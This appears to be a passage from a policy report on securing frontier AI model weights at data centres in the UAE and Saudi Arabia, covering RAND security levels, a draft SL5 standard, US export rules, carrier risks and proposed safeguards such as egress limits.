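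The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about output limits. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. Based on the arithmetic, each side could be right about a different workload. A strict limit causes little disruption on a server that stores an unreleased model, but it would shut down a public chatbot if the operator applied it to the whole service.

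RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5. It also thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state.

#### The 2026 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, an industry group, has since begun turning the top level into detailed requirements. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief were among those who contributed ideas.

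The draft forbids any connection between the protected network and outside networks. The most valuable weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each fit inside one building and have a physical limit on outgoing data. Enclaves may not connect directly to each other over a network. A company that wants to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives.

Less sensitive parts of the protected network may extend over several sites. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that one faulty product does not expose the traffic. The draft leaves open whether even this could secure a long-distance link against a state. If not, Thiergart and colleagues say, training one model across distant sites might be impossible or might require couriers to carry updates between them daily.

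Stargate UAE could not follow this design and still serve the public over the internet. The draft is meant mainly for companies that use advanced models internally, especially to automate AI research. A developer that applied it would keep those models out of the public part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which would receive only models that needed less protection.

Output limits also protect only large files. Even at 13 kilobits per second, a 100-kilobyte description of a new training method would leave a campus in about a minute. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier approach to methods for improving AI systems and identifies 44 ways to attack them. Such a method can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

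### What the American agreements require

The United States could have made network protections a condition of supplying the chips. It is hard to tell whether it did, because the security terms of its agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia are mostly secret.

The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* outlines the first approvals, from November 2025. G42 and Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The requirements do not appear to be public. They may have included encryption or egress monitoring, or they may have dealt only with keeping the chips out of China.

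Since July 2026, the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations* (2026) has allowed approved organisations to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The approved organisations include Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI, Oracle, Microsoft and xAI. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless the US Commerce Department decides otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

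Approval under the rule depends on who finally receives and uses the chips, not on who carries the data. The approval for government agencies does not extend to state-owned corporations, so e& would need its own approval to receive such chips, but it needs none to connect a campus that houses them.

OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate Stargate UAE, but the July rule does not require an American operator, and G42 may receive chips for its own use. The American role therefore seems to rest on the partners' contracts and the wider agreement between the governments.

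Cisco's public role is to supply network equipment and security. No published term puts Cisco in charge of the campus border or specifies who may log in to its devices, and an American router offers little protection if the wrong company administers it.

The July rule does not apply to Saudi Arabia, so Humain presumably still has to meet the conditions of its November approval. No published term explains how those conditions affect Humain's links to stc.

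No public term in either country covers carriers, cable landing stations or the control of encryption keys. The July rule lists some categories of encryption equipment, but only to decide who may receive it. The secret parts of the Gulf agreements may contain something like the security agreements that foreign-owned carriers have had to sign in the United States. A tenant can keep its own encryption keys without help from either government, but it would probably need American backing to get du's landing station inspected.

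### Are weights harder to protect abroad?

Before the 2025 agreements, Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told the newsletter Transformer that model weights would be "significantly harder" to secure in data centres abroad. Konstantin Pilz of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, expected at the time that China would find it much easier to steal models trained there, partly because American agencies had less ability to investigate and prevent theft in other countries.

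The network evidence only partly supports this view. Encryption works as well in Abu Dhabi as in Virginia, and the Salt Typhoon hackers got into carriers in the United States. If a tenant encrypts its links and controls the points where data leaves its network, changing the carrier makes little difference to the chance that someone reads the weights in transit.

Pilz's point about investigation is stronger. After a theft, a carrier's records could show where the data went after it left the tenant's last router. American investigators could get AT&T's records with a court order, but they would normally need the UAE's help to get e&'s. The UAE might cooperate fully if China were the suspect, but it would have much less reason to if the evidence pointed to one of its own agencies.

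The July rule has made this concern more pressing. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that state-backed companies such as G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. It also argues that weights may be harder to protect in the Gulf because the American government has less visibility and legal authority there. The rule also removed limits on remote access from China to data centres in the UAE.

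The rule probably did reduce officials' authority, since a licence gives them something to withdraw when a company breaks its conditions. It is less certain that the rule weakened any protection on the network, because the earlier conditions are secret and nobody outside the agreements can tell whether they required an egress limit or an independent monitor. OpenAI can still impose both on its own machines.

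Leber and colleagues also report that Emirati officials have promised to make G42 an American company with mostly American investors. That would give Washington more oversight of G42, the landlord whose staff are closest to the machines, but the carriers would remain under Emirati control.

### Can American operators manage the risk?

The research firm SemiAnalysis took a more optimistic view when the agreements were announced. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, wrote that the deals raised real concerns but "none that the US can't address". They expected American cloud companies, or firms closely linked to them, to operate most of the computing power, and they proposed four layers of protection:

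- **Cyber defences** would separate customers from one another, with American-led teams testing the systems for weaknesses.
- **Hardware controls** would keep weights in protected storage and limit every channel that could carry them out.
- **Physical security** would include cameras and surprise inspections.
- **Protection against spies** would include background checks, staff training and cooperation with American and Emirati intelligence agencies.

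The network evidence most strongly supports the hardware controls. A limit on the operator's own equipment works whoever owns the fibre outside, and it would slow a thief even if e& were helping. Patel and colleagues also describe a sudden spike in egress as a clear sign of theft. Monitoring for spikes would catch a careless thief, but a patient one could stay within the normal variation of a busy public link.

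Surprise inspections protect weights less than they protect chips. The article quotes David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, who said that someone could simply visit a data centre and count the server racks. A count would reveal missing chips, but a thief who copies weights leaves every rack in place. An inspector would have to look for unrecorded cables and check who could change the egress limit.

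Cooperation with Emirati intelligence could help a tenant against Chinese or Iranian spies, but the tenant can't rely on it for protection from the UAE itself. The same is true of any plan that depends on e& to report suspicious traffic.

The optimists therefore have a good case that an American operator could control the network risk, but there is much less evidence that one has. Patel and colleagues recommended safeguards before the campus existed, and neither OpenAI nor Oracle has published the egress limits or monitoring arrangements for Abu Dhabi.

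Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists weight theft, the host's legal powers and long-term dependence among the risks but does not rule out foreign sites. It argues that the decision should depend on the work a site does, who operates it and what conditions apply.

The network evidence supports judging each workload separately. Running finished models that already serve the public is the easiest to justify, because their weights seldom need to leave the site. Training an unreleased model is harder to justify, because its weights are worth more and the operator may need to send out checkpoints. By that standard, xAI's planned training site in Saudi Arabia would need more protection than Stargate UAE, if Stargate only runs finished models.

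Who operates the site matters as much as who carries its traffic. Brookings points out that a host government may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change how they run their systems. If xAI had encrypted its links properly, stc could hand over only ciphertext. An order to Humain could be more dangerous if Humain's staff could log in to the machines or raise the egress limit.
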